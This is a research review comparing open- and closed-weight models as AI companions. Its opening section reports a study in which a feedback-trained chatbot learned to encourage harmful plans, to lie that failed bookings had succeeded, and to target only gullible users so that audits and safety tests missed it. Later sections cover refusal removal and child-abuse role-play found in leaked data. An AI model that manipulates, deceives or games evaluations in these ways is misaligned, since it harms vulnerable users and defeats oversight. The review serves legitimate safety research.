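In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to using drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. At the start, the model almost always responded appropriately. Within a few rounds of training it encouraged them, and it became more extreme as training went on. In another setting, users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

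Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding bad advice, since it is unrealistic to assume that every user does. Background text about each user gave the model a hint by portraying the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged the susceptible users' harmful plans and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

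An outside auditor would find this difficult to catch. In a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, but an auditor who read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users would expect to find only two of them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

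The experiment shows what this kind of training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The therapy conversations were only one exchange long, so the experiment could not test whether the model would make someone dependent over time. Real users don't come with a few lines of background text describing their weaknesses, as those in the experiment did, but months of messages to a companion could easily reveal as much.

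### The same training on a closed model

These effects mostly do not depend on a model's weights being public. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on the harmless Alpaca data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The share of its replies that received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, a larger increase in percentage points than Llama's. Screening the training data for harmful content would not have prevented this, because the data contained none.

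GPT-4o also became less accurate when Ibrahim and colleagues trained it for warmth, though its accuracy fell less than the Qwen model's. They see the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 as a sign that the same trade-off between warmth and accuracy already affects commercial products.

Chai's method would work on a closed model without access to its weights. A builder could request four replies, score them with its own reward model and show the user only one. The model developer's filters would check all four replies but would probably let through one that clings to the user.

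Williams and colleagues tested feedback training mainly on a single open model, so their evidence about closed models is indirect. They argue that manipulation comes from rewarding a model for approval that it can win by harmful means, and that the training method matters little. If so, a closed model trained on the same kind of ratings would face the same risk, and the owner of a popular chatbot has far more of these ratings than a small companion company does.

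Open weights matter more for who can check the retrained model. The owner of a closed model can add safety examples to every customer's training data and test the new version before anyone uses it, whereas with a downloaded open model only the builder can take these precautions. Adding safety examples is only a partial remedy. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies graded most harmful fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still far above its level before this training.

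## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models as companions

Several research groups have each tested open and closed models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test conversations with one set of scoring rules. In most of these tests, the choice of model mattered far more than whether its weights were public, though some recent closed models did clearly better on one large benchmark. The comparison matters because if open-weight models behaved worse than closed ones before anyone altered them, even a builder who added only a persona would start from a less safe model.

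### How CompanionEval works

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its benchmark, CompanionEval, covers 13 kinds of harm. Four concern the relationship between user and companion: disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity. The other nine are more general, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. Claude Opus 5 divided these categories into 135 specific behaviours, such as making a user doubt an accurate memory, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand.

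They then built the simulated users from a list of 23 attributes, including age, occupation, mood and number of close friends. GPT-4o chose the attributes relevant to each harm category, removed impossible combinations such as a married schoolchild, and wrote descriptions of 100 users per category, or 1,300 in all. For each user it also wrote a matching companion character and a two-sentence scenario that would give the character a chance to misbehave.

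For example, if the behaviour is making the user feel guilty, the user might be an anxious nurse with few friends and the character a protective old classmate. After a bad shift, she tells him that she will be offline all weekend with her sister. The dialogue is safe if he wishes her a good weekend, and unsafe if he asks how she can leave him alone after everything he has done for her.

Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the user, with instructions to keep pushing towards the target behaviour without naming it. The model under test plays the character and is given only the character's description and the conversation so far. Claude Sonnet 5 then labels the dialogue unsafe if any of the character's replies showed the target behaviour. Liao and colleagues ran every setting at four lengths (one, three, five and seven exchanges), starting a new dialogue each time.

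### The spread within each group

Across ten models, the share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.80% with one exchange to 19.71% with three, 25.08% with five and 28.14% with seven.

| Model (developer) | Weights | Unsafe, one exchange | Unsafe, seven exchanges | Average of four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
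| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google) | Closed | 9.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | Closed | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | Closed | 23.2% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| **Mean of closed models** | | 10.8% | 29.3% | 22.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (Xiaomi) | Open | 2.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | Open | 3.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | Open | 2.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
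| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Open | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Open | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |
| **Mean of open models** | | 8.8% | 27.0% | 19.4% |

The open models did slightly better on average, failing in 19.4% of dialogues against 22.0% for the closed models. But a gap of 2.6 points means little when the best and worst models in each group are more than 36 points apart. Without Doubao, the closed average would fall to 17.3%, below the open average. Public weights by themselves don't seem to make a model a worse companion, since MiMo, an open model, failed in 7% of dialogues and GPT-4o mini, a closed one, failed in 36%.

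The sample of ten models is small and somewhat odd. The closed models are mostly cheaper, lighter versions rather than their developers' flagships, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. The safest closed model failed only about half as often as the safest open one, so a comparison of the best open and closed models might favour the closed ones.

The percentages depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a trial on 130 settings and three models, 18.7% of dialogues were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, but only 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it drew out the most failures, so the 28% is a result under pressure and not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The judge, however, agreed closely with human labels on 390 dialogues, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

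Longer dialogues are more often unsafe partly because one unsafe reply makes a dialogue unsafe, and seven exchanges give the model seven chances to produce one. If every reply independently had a 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the share of unsafe seven-exchange dialogues would be 1 − 0.902⁷, or about 51%. The actual figure is lower, probably because failures cluster in certain models and settings. The rise with length therefore doesn't establish that later replies are worse than earlier ones, but a one-message test would still miss about two thirds of the failures that seven exchanges expose.

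Liao and colleagues also report that 84% of the unsafe seven-exchange dialogues first went wrong after the opening reply. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because it implies that only 4.6% of all seven-exchange dialogues failed at the first reply, compared with 9.8% when the dialogue ended after that reply. Perhaps the judge sometimes quoted a serious later reply instead of a milder earlier one.

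### Manipulation, control and infidelity

Models that are safe on general content can still treat a user badly within the relationship. Liao and colleagues found that the five safest models, two closed and three open, produced unsafe dialogues in 6.37% of tests on the nine general categories and 9.54% of tests on the four relational ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, had a failure rate near zero in several general categories but a rate of 27% for infidelity.

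Infidelity accounts for almost all of the difference. The five models' rates for it average 18.6%, while their rates for disregard, control and manipulation average about 6.5%, nearly the same as for general content. The models still manipulate, control or disregard users in about one dialogue in 15 when a simulated user pushes them to, but they are no worse at avoiding these harms than other harms.

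The importance of the infidelity result is debatable. The category includes a companion who declares love for someone else while in a relationship with the user. This could distress someone deeply attached to the character, but it is also common in romantic fiction. The instructions for writing characters suggested types such as an ex-partner or a possessive lover, so a model could fail some tests by playing its assigned character well. A builder has to decide how far a character may go before the model should drop the role. Liao and colleagues used the failed dialogues to train a guard model, CompanionGuard, which a later section covers.

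### How models respond to affection

A chatbot can encourage attachment without doing anything that CompanionEval would count as unsafe. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models reply when a user treats them as a companion. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, analysed 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship and listed user behaviours such as naming the chatbot, declaring love for it or preferring it to people. Three open models together wrote 12 messages for each of 31 behaviours, and 368 messages remained after the researchers removed four poor ones.

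Each tested model replies once to each message, and another model, Qwen-3, rates the reply for two sets of traits. The traits that reinforce companionship are agreeing too readily, claiming human-like feelings, trying to keep the user talking and presenting the AI as better than other people. The traits that keep boundaries are directing the user to other people, admitting that the model is no substitute for a professional, mentioning its limits as a program and declining a human role.

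Many replies express warmth and also set a boundary. In one message, the user said the model was the only one who truly understood them. Google's open model Gemma-3 replied that it did not experience things as humans do, but added, "It really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Microsoft's open model Phi-4 said it was glad the user felt supported and suggested a professional counsellor for more personal help.

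All four models in the 2025 study reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries. The open model Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Phi-4, also open, reinforced it least, while the closed models o3-mini and Claude Sonnet fell in between. The project's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, where a higher score evidently means more reinforcement, gives Gemma-3 95.2, Phi-4 59.5 and four closed models between 74.6 and 80.8. The gap between Gemma-3 and Phi-4 is widest for messages from vulnerable users, such as those who are grieving or lonely, where Gemma-3 scores 96.4 and Phi-4 35.7. Claude Sonnet scores 91.7 on these messages, close to Gemma-3.

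A builder who picks a free model for its price or size could therefore get one at either extreme. But reinforcing companionship is not necessarily harmful. Kaffee and colleagues count even "I'm really glad to hear" as reinforcement, and a lonely person might reasonably want to hear it. Their test also stops after one reply, so it measures a model's manner but not how a relationship develops.

### Where recent closed models are ahead

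Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer difference between open and closed models in *EUDAIMONIA*. They collected 969 opening messages, a third taken directly from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from real ones. They checked the replies of 26 models for nine undesirable behaviours, including flattery, claims to have feelings, tactics for prolonging the conversation, and failing to disclose being an AI to a user who seems to think it is a person. xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. The open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family failed about 55% to 65%, and newer versions were not clearly better than older ones.

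Closed weights alone do not explain the low failure rates, since the worst of the 26 models, Grok-3, was also closed. It failed 67.3% of the checks and was released only 19 months before Grok-4.7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nearly 60%. A developer's training priorities are a likelier explanation, since Huang and colleagues found that neither general ability nor extra reasoning time before a reply reliably reduced failures. Larger Qwen models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but even the 32-billion-parameter version failed 54.9%.

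The comparison also includes only two families of open models, DeepSeek and Qwen. These families also supplied the two worst open models in CompanionEval, and Huang and colleagues did not test MiMo, GLM or MiniMax, which did well there. Their results are good evidence that the best recent closed models avoid attachment-building replies better than DeepSeek and Qwen do, but little evidence about other open models. Builders who want a companion with Grok-4.7's restraint still can't download that model, and would have to pay xAI for access or train an open model to behave similarly.

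*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested the emotional skills of 28 models, each of which talked to 500 simulated users for 20 exchanges, in both English and Chinese. Three judge models rated them on ten skills, such as recognising emotions, staying with uncertainty instead of rushing to advice, and challenging a user gently. Open and closed models were mixed throughout the ranking, although the top three in English (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4) were all closed. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fourth but failed almost 60% of Huang and colleagues' checks, which suggests that a model can be good at comforting people and bad at discouraging them from getting attached.

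GPT-4o, whose retirement prompted the #keep4o protest, came second to last in both languages, so people can become deeply attached to a model that scores poorly on these skills. Liu and colleagues had no human counsellors to compare the models with, and the scores may not measure what users value.

### What happens in longer conversations

Companion users may talk to the same character for months, far beyond the 20 exchanges in Liu and colleagues' test. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how well three open models kept refusing a harmful request over up to 51 replies. They measured depth as the number of messages after the opening request, counting both the user's and the model's, so the model's first reply is at depth 1 and its 51st is at depth 101.

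Every conversation began with a request for either specialised medical advice or dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the guard model Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message on both sides up to depth 11 and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, repeating this ten times. The number of paths doubles with each message, so for depth 101 they instead sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request.

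| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These figures are for individual replies at a given depth, so the fall can't be due to longer conversations giving a model more chances to fail, as it can in CompanionEval. One possible cause is that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. Consistent with this, the classifier labelled the simulated user's messages as milder over time, while the model's replies kept getting worse. But a mild question such as "and what comes next?" can still serve a dangerous aim.

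The experiment used only two requests, neither about companionship, and a user who never gave up or changed the subject. A single classifier made all the judgements, and a different one, or a human, might have judged some replies differently. The attacker was a copy of the model being tested, so a low score could reflect a persuasive attacker as much as a weak defender. Salmani and Lewis tested no closed models, so their results don't show that open ones stop refusing sooner. The finding matters most for self-hosted chatbots and apps without filters, where the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard against a persistent user.

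Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, came closer to everyday companionship by simulating 30 days of conversation between six models and users aged 3 to 29. The simulated users had low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability, and their psychological states changed from day to day. Each day's conversation received a safety score from 0 to 4. The closed model GPT-5 was safest overall and the open model DeepSeek-V3 least safe. Another open model, Qwen3-235B, was the safest of the six with the least vulnerable users but not with the others.

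Shen and colleagues also measured the share of trials whose average score by day 30 was still at or above their first day's score. It ranged from 37.5% for the open MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for the closed GPT-4o, with GPT-5 second lowest at 43.1%. This measure penalizes models that start well, since a trial that begins with a perfect 4 cannot improve, which may be why GPT-5, the safest model overall, appears to decline so much.

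Replies related to emotional dependence were among the weakest, averaging 2.78. The lowest of the 24 specific scores, 1.92, was for encouraging young adults to be independent. Shen and colleagues found that problems with dependence tended to appear early in the 30 days, so a short test may catch a model that encourages dependence.

### From tested models to finished products

None of these tests measured how a model's replies affect the people who use it. Some of the opening messages in Huang and colleagues' collection came from real people, but those people never saw the 26 models' replies. A simulated user can write that it feels abandoned, but it cannot show whether a real person would lose sleep or neglect friends. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the behaviours they measure as precursors of harm, and say that measuring harm would require following users over time.

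The benchmarks also can't predict how a model will behave after a builder alters it. Qwen3-32B failed six times as often as MiMo in CompanionEval, but nobody has checked whether that gap would remain if both models received the same role-play training or had their refusals removed. Only tests of finished products, such as the audit of 16 platforms in a later section, can show what difference a builder's training, filters and persona instructions make.

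In Liu and colleagues' ranking, the three models that developers had optimised for role-play, two Doubao character models and MiniMax-M2-her, all came near the bottom, below general-purpose models from the same companies. They were weakest at validating emotions, staying with uncertainty and challenging the user. Role-play training may explain the gap, but so could differences in age or size, because the ranking does not compare the same model before and after such training.

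## Measurements of the models behind uncensored chatbot products

The benchmarks above tested models largely as their developers released them, but many chatbot products run on models that someone has since altered. Three studies have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face, and two of them also traced these models into applications. The three counts range from 8,608 to more than 12,000, but most entries in the two larger counts are compressed copies of other models. There are probably a few thousand distinct uncensored models, and researchers found only about a hundred of them in the web services they could examine.

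### Three ways of counting

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for repositories with words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions, and had found 8,608 by September 2025. A repository usually holds one model. Because the search relied on these labels, it included role-play models that still refuse harmful requests and missed uncensored models labelled without such words. It also can't show what share of uncensored models are for role-play, because "roleplay" was one of the search terms.

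Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models whose descriptions don't identify them as uncensored. They collected 17,104 candidates and mapped which models had been fine-tuned, merged or compressed to make others, and with what training data. They then trained a classifier on 2,436 models that they already knew to be uncensored or not. The classifier would probably mark a model as uncensored if its maker had trained an uncensored model on a collection of toxic replies, even if the new model's description didn't mention safety. In tests on the known models, the classifier was right about 99% of the time, but the status of those models came mostly from their makers' descriptions, so this figure measures agreement with descriptions more than with behaviour. The classifier marked 11,598 models as uncensored.

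For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security firm 10a Labs searched in English, Chinese and Japanese and added everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The firm did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Up to September 2025 | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
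| Total repositories | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | About half | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | About half | 2,951 | 3,471 originals, 547 merges, 178 datasets |

The two larger counts roughly agree when compressed copies are excluded. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, which comes to about 1,600 over the 18 months to the end of June 2025. Lin and colleagues counted 2,951 models, including 744 merges. The remaining 2,200 or so include some from 2022 and 2023, which 10a Labs did not cover.

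Much of 10a Labs' total is more recent. In November 2025 people began using Heretic, the program that automates removing refusals, and output rose to about 338 originals a month. NPR reported that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with refusals removed by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. The 6,000 figure presumably includes compressed copies.

Lin and colleagues' total also includes early base models that never had refusal training, such as GPT-J (the model behind Chai's engagement experiments), the similar GPT-Neo, and Mistral-7B-v0.1. These models lack safeguards, but their inclusion doesn't show that anyone wanted to remove safeguards.

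These general-purpose models also distort the download figures. Mistral-7B-v0.1 accounts for about 20 million downloads, and the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of the list's total. Many people download a base model for research or as a starting point for their own training. Sokhansanj, whose keywords would miss most base models, counted 43.1 million downloads across all the repositories that reported a figure, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen chat model at the time.

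### How often uncensored models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or help with a crime. GPT-5 judged the replies, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied in 299 of 300 sampled cases. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. (10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models, citing an earlier preprint of the study.) A weakly trained DeepSeek model, which complied with 39% of requests, raised the unmodified average; the other four averaged about 14%.

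Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by favouring large, recent ones and taking one from each family, so the 80% may not hold for the thousands of smaller or older models. However, size made no clear difference among those tested, and a model with 14 billion weights did better than several larger ones.

Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored models on 55 harmful requests and got a similar result. The models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 models that still had their safeguards. Abliteration raised the rate from 12.5% to 68.0%. Compression hardly changed the rate, which was 71.9% for the original uncensored models and 68.1% for their compressed copies.

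The models answered 66% of requests about child abuse and 40% of requests for adult content, the lowest rate of any category. The low rate for adult content is surprising because developers advertise many of these models for sexual role-play. The scoring may partly explain it, since Lin and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", even if the model went on to comply.

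Both tests used single requests to a bare model, with no persona or filter.

### Why copies outlast the original

On Hugging Face, the people who uncensor models and the people who compress them are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that made uncensored models and 1,011 that posted compressed copies of them. Only 24% of the accounts that made uncensored models also posted compressed copies. Most of those that made uncensored models published just one, but three accounts posted 52% of all the compressed copies. The most prolific of the three had posted 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public.

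Each copy is a separate set of files under another account, so the copies remain when the maker or Hugging Face deletes the original. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but a few popular makers raise that average. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged about two. An obscure model that nobody has copied could still disappear if its maker's account is deleted.

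Lin and colleagues also looked for their 11,598 models on five smaller hosting platforms and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. Most were on the Chinese platforms OpenCSG and ModelScope. Deleting every copy on Hugging Face would not affect the copies on these other platforms.

10a Labs reports that one account had posted 936 compressed copies, the second-most of any account. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the firm had collected its data. The firm writes that copies of the models are still available elsewhere. This is likely, since the account had only repackaged other people's work, but the firm does not report how many it could still find. Because so few accounts post most of the copies, removing one of them affects far more files than removing a typical model maker's account.

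### From 853 advertised services to 52

To find out which products use these models, Lin and colleagues searched five general directories of AI tools and took every entry from two directories of sexual chatbots. This produced 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. The researchers could identify the underlying models for 65 of them, using settings pages, user forums and data sent between the site and the browser. Fifty-two of those 65 ran at least one uncensored open model.

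Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 applications. Fifteen offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual storytelling. Some offered more than one service. One model that its maker had labelled for sexual role-play and storytelling appeared in 18 of the applications.

Of the 65 uncensored services whose models were identified, 52 (80%) ran on uncensored open models. The models behind the other 123 services are unknown, so the share among all 188 could be anywhere from 28% to 93%. The unidentified services may well differ from the rest, because a service that is breaking a licence or a closed developer's rules has a reason to hide its model.

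The choice of directories also affected the results. Two of the seven list only sexual chatbots, which raises the share of role-play. A companion app that runs on open models, as Character.AI does, would be left out if it wasn't marketed as uncensored.

Open-weight models were also only part of what these services offered. In 37 of the 52 applications, users could choose a closed model such as GPT-4o or an open model with its safeguards intact. Other features did not depend on open weights. Of the 37 role-play applications, 29 had characters that users could employ for role-play about child sexual abuse, and 11 hid their sexual characters until the user turned on a switch, which also helps the characters avoid automated checks. The builders could have removed those characters whichever model they used.

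### Licence violations

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the applications complied with their models' licences. The 52 applications used 98 uncensored open models, 25 of which had licences that forbid commercial use. By their count, 25 of the 52 applications used at least one of these models commercially, in breach of its licence.

These violations concern money rather than safety, since a service that gave away access to the same model would comply with the licence but be no safer for its users. Another 21 of the models, used by 19 applications, had licences with limited restrictions, including the Llama licences. Lin and colleagues assessed only whether each licence allowed commercial use, so their figures don't show how often builders break rules on content such as the promotion of self-harm.

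Even so, nearly half of the services ignored a licence term that is much easier to check than how a chatbot treats lonely people. This suggests that licences alone do little to restrain developers of this kind.

### Muah.AI

It can be hard for users to know which model a chatbot runs on. Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" service, listed "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)" in its menu. Lin and colleagues worked out from user discussions that these were two models from Dolphin, a well-known uncensored family, one built on a Mistral model and the other on Meta's Llama 3. Both were compressed copies that a different account had posted. The researchers concluded that Muah.AI had renamed the models to hide where they came from.

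Memberships cost from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the higher tiers included GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Customers who paid more could therefore switch from a small uncensored model to a closed one whose developer had its own rules. The service had more than 14,000 active users on its Discord forum, and 183 of them had mentioned paying, so it had at least 183 subscribers.

In September 2024 a hacker stole Muah.AI's database. *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), a notice from the breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned, reported 1.9 million exposed email addresses. The stolen data included image prompts, many of which described the sexual exploitation of children. Journalists who saw the data found many users trying to create chatbots that would role-play child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*. The database linked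 these requests to email addresses, many of which appeared to contain real names.

The requests show what users wanted, but not necessarily what they got. Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* described users as trying, and possibly managing, to simulate abuse. Muah.AI had rules against child characters and had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found that some users evaded the rules by describing an adult who plays a child. A model with strong refusal training might have declined to continue some of these conversations, so using an uncensored model here probably removed a useful second barrier.

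The breach was an ordinary security failure. The hacker told 404 Media that the site was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and that its vulnerabilities were quick to find. In April 2026, another service lost data on more than 100,000 users, including their image prompts, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. A company can store intimate requests carelessly whether it runs an open model or pays for a closed one.

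### Companies that sell uncensored models openly

Some companies advertise what Muah.AI concealed. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, according to 10a Labs, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several that Venice describes as uncensored. Venice commissioned Dolphin's creator to make one of the uncensored models from a Mistral model, and reports that it refuses 2.2% of requests. Other accounts then posted 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Venice also sells access to a model for uncensored role-play, so developers of companion apps can rent one without owning hardware.

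Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the technique, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The model it released in August 2026 is GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of the safeguards removed. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026), a company spokesperson said that its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and critics called the release reckless and asked for regulation. The company launched a cheaper version in October, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026).

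Abliteration advertises on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, to security testers, content-moderation teams, researchers and government contractors, not to makers of companion apps. The company also offers customers a tool for limiting what the model may do, so a customer could build a fairly strict product on it.

Because these companies run the models on their own servers, they could filter messages or end a careless builder's access, just as the developer of a closed model could. But Abliteration advertises that it retains no data by default, so it would have no records showing a user's growing dependence.

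### Hobby projects

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic existed, so a larger supply of uncensored models can't have started it. 10a Labs attributes the increase to easier installation, which fits the timing but is hard to prove.

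| Type of application | Number | Share of 1,643 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored chatbots | About 610 | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 257 | 16% |
| Document processing | About 260 | 16% |
| Sexual role-play | 76 | 5% |
| Sexual storytelling | 16 | 1% |
| Everything else | About 420 | 26% |

Sexual role-play makes up 5% of this collection, compared with 71% of the web services that Lin and colleagues traced. The most likely explanation is that the collection comes from GitHub, where programmers share tools with one another, while a company that sells an AI girlfriend has little reason to publish its code. The role-play and storytelling projects were also obscure, with an average of 3.7 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Some of the general chatbots may serve as companions too, since that requires only a persona, and 110 of the 1,643 projects mention the messaging app Telegram,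 where people can use a chatbot without technical skill.

10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, with no category for harmless ones. Lin and colleagues examined a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications by hand. They judged most benign and only 14 malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. 10a Labs counts a private document reader that runs on an uncensored model as ambiguous, while Lin and colleagues count it as benign. An adult who writes erotic fiction with a chatbot might object to both studies' definitions of malicious use.

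### Exposed servers and private use

The closest look at what people actually type into self-hosted models came from computers mistakenly left open to the public. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) scanned the internet for exposed computers running llama.cpp, a free program for using open models. It found about 400 at any one time, and 117 of them let strangers read the messages users sent to the model.

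Of the 117 systems, 50 showed only a standard physics test question and 44 showed no message. Three were running long erotic role-plays, each on a different model. UpGuard recorded the messages on two of these every minute for 24 hours and collected 952 distinct messages, about 40 an hour, covering 108 scenarios. Five scenarios involved sexual activity with fictional children, some as young as seven. The busiest had 150 messages in the day.

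WIRED reported in *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) that UpGuard could not connect the messages to any website or company. UpGuard's research director thought they probably came from small set-ups, possibly run by individuals. However, the messages were in five languages, which would be odd if each server had only one user. The data contained no usernames, so the 150 messages could have come from one person or from several people who liked the same character.

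Two servers over one day are far too few to estimate how people use private chatbots. They are also unusual, because a properly set up server would not have appeared in the scan.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a much larger scan, which found 175,000 exposed computers in 130 countries over 293 days. All of them ran Ollama, another free program for open models, and a core group of 23,000 produced most of the activity. The Hacker News (2026) reported that only 201 of the computers, about 0.1%, used instructions that remove safeguards. That count would not include a computer that ran an uncensored model with ordinary instructions, and the scan did not measure how many people were using the models on these computers as companions.

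When someone runs a chatbot on a properly secured home computer, the only public trace may be one more download on the model's page. Sokhansanj explains that downloads are a poor measure of users. Someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model fifty times in a year, a company can download it once and serve it to a million people, and someone who copies the file from a friend isn't counted at all.

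## Audits of companion products and reported incidents

Character platforms such as Character.AI give harmful answers several times as often as general-purpose models do. The best evidence is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), an audit of 16 platforms. The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the test questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Seven of those ten models have open weights, so open weights alone can't explain the difference.

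### The audit of 16 character platforms

Wei and colleagues chose popular platforms from a directory of AI tools. The largest, Character.AI and JanitorAI, each had more than 100 million visits a month, and the smallest, Botify AI, had about 500,000. The researchers left out apps such as Replika that give each user a single long-term companion.

On each platform, the researchers tested 100 popular characters and 100 others picked at random from the default listing. The 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark covering 16 kinds of harm, such as toxic content, fraud and false beliefs. The researchers split the questions among the popular characters, 50 each, and did the same with the random characters, which gave 10,000 answers per platform and 160,000 in all. They asked each question twice in a row in a new chat, partly because some characters open with a fixed reply whatever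 the user writes.

A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. It matched human labels on 85% of 500 sampled answers, so its error rate is too low to produce a gap of 47 percentage points. Sexual content did not count against characters that were allowed to produce it.

Joyland gave unsafe answers to 80% of questions, the highest rate of any platform. LoveScape had the lowest rate, at just under 39%, but all of the ordinary models stayed below 25%. Of these, the open models were two Qwen models, two Llama models, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B, and the closed models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

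The gap was especially wide on questions about false beliefs and unfair portrayals of groups. The ordinary models almost never failed these, while the typical platform failed about 60% of them. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still failed 46% of the questions about it, which is a particular concern for users under 18.

Wei and colleagues got the 65.1% figure from the benchmark's harder questions, which were designed to draw out harmful answers, so it does not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. They accept that fiction needs unpleasant characters, and a villain who insults the hero may be doing what the user wanted. They are more worried by villains who give criminal advice that would work in real life.

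### Why the gap has no single explanation

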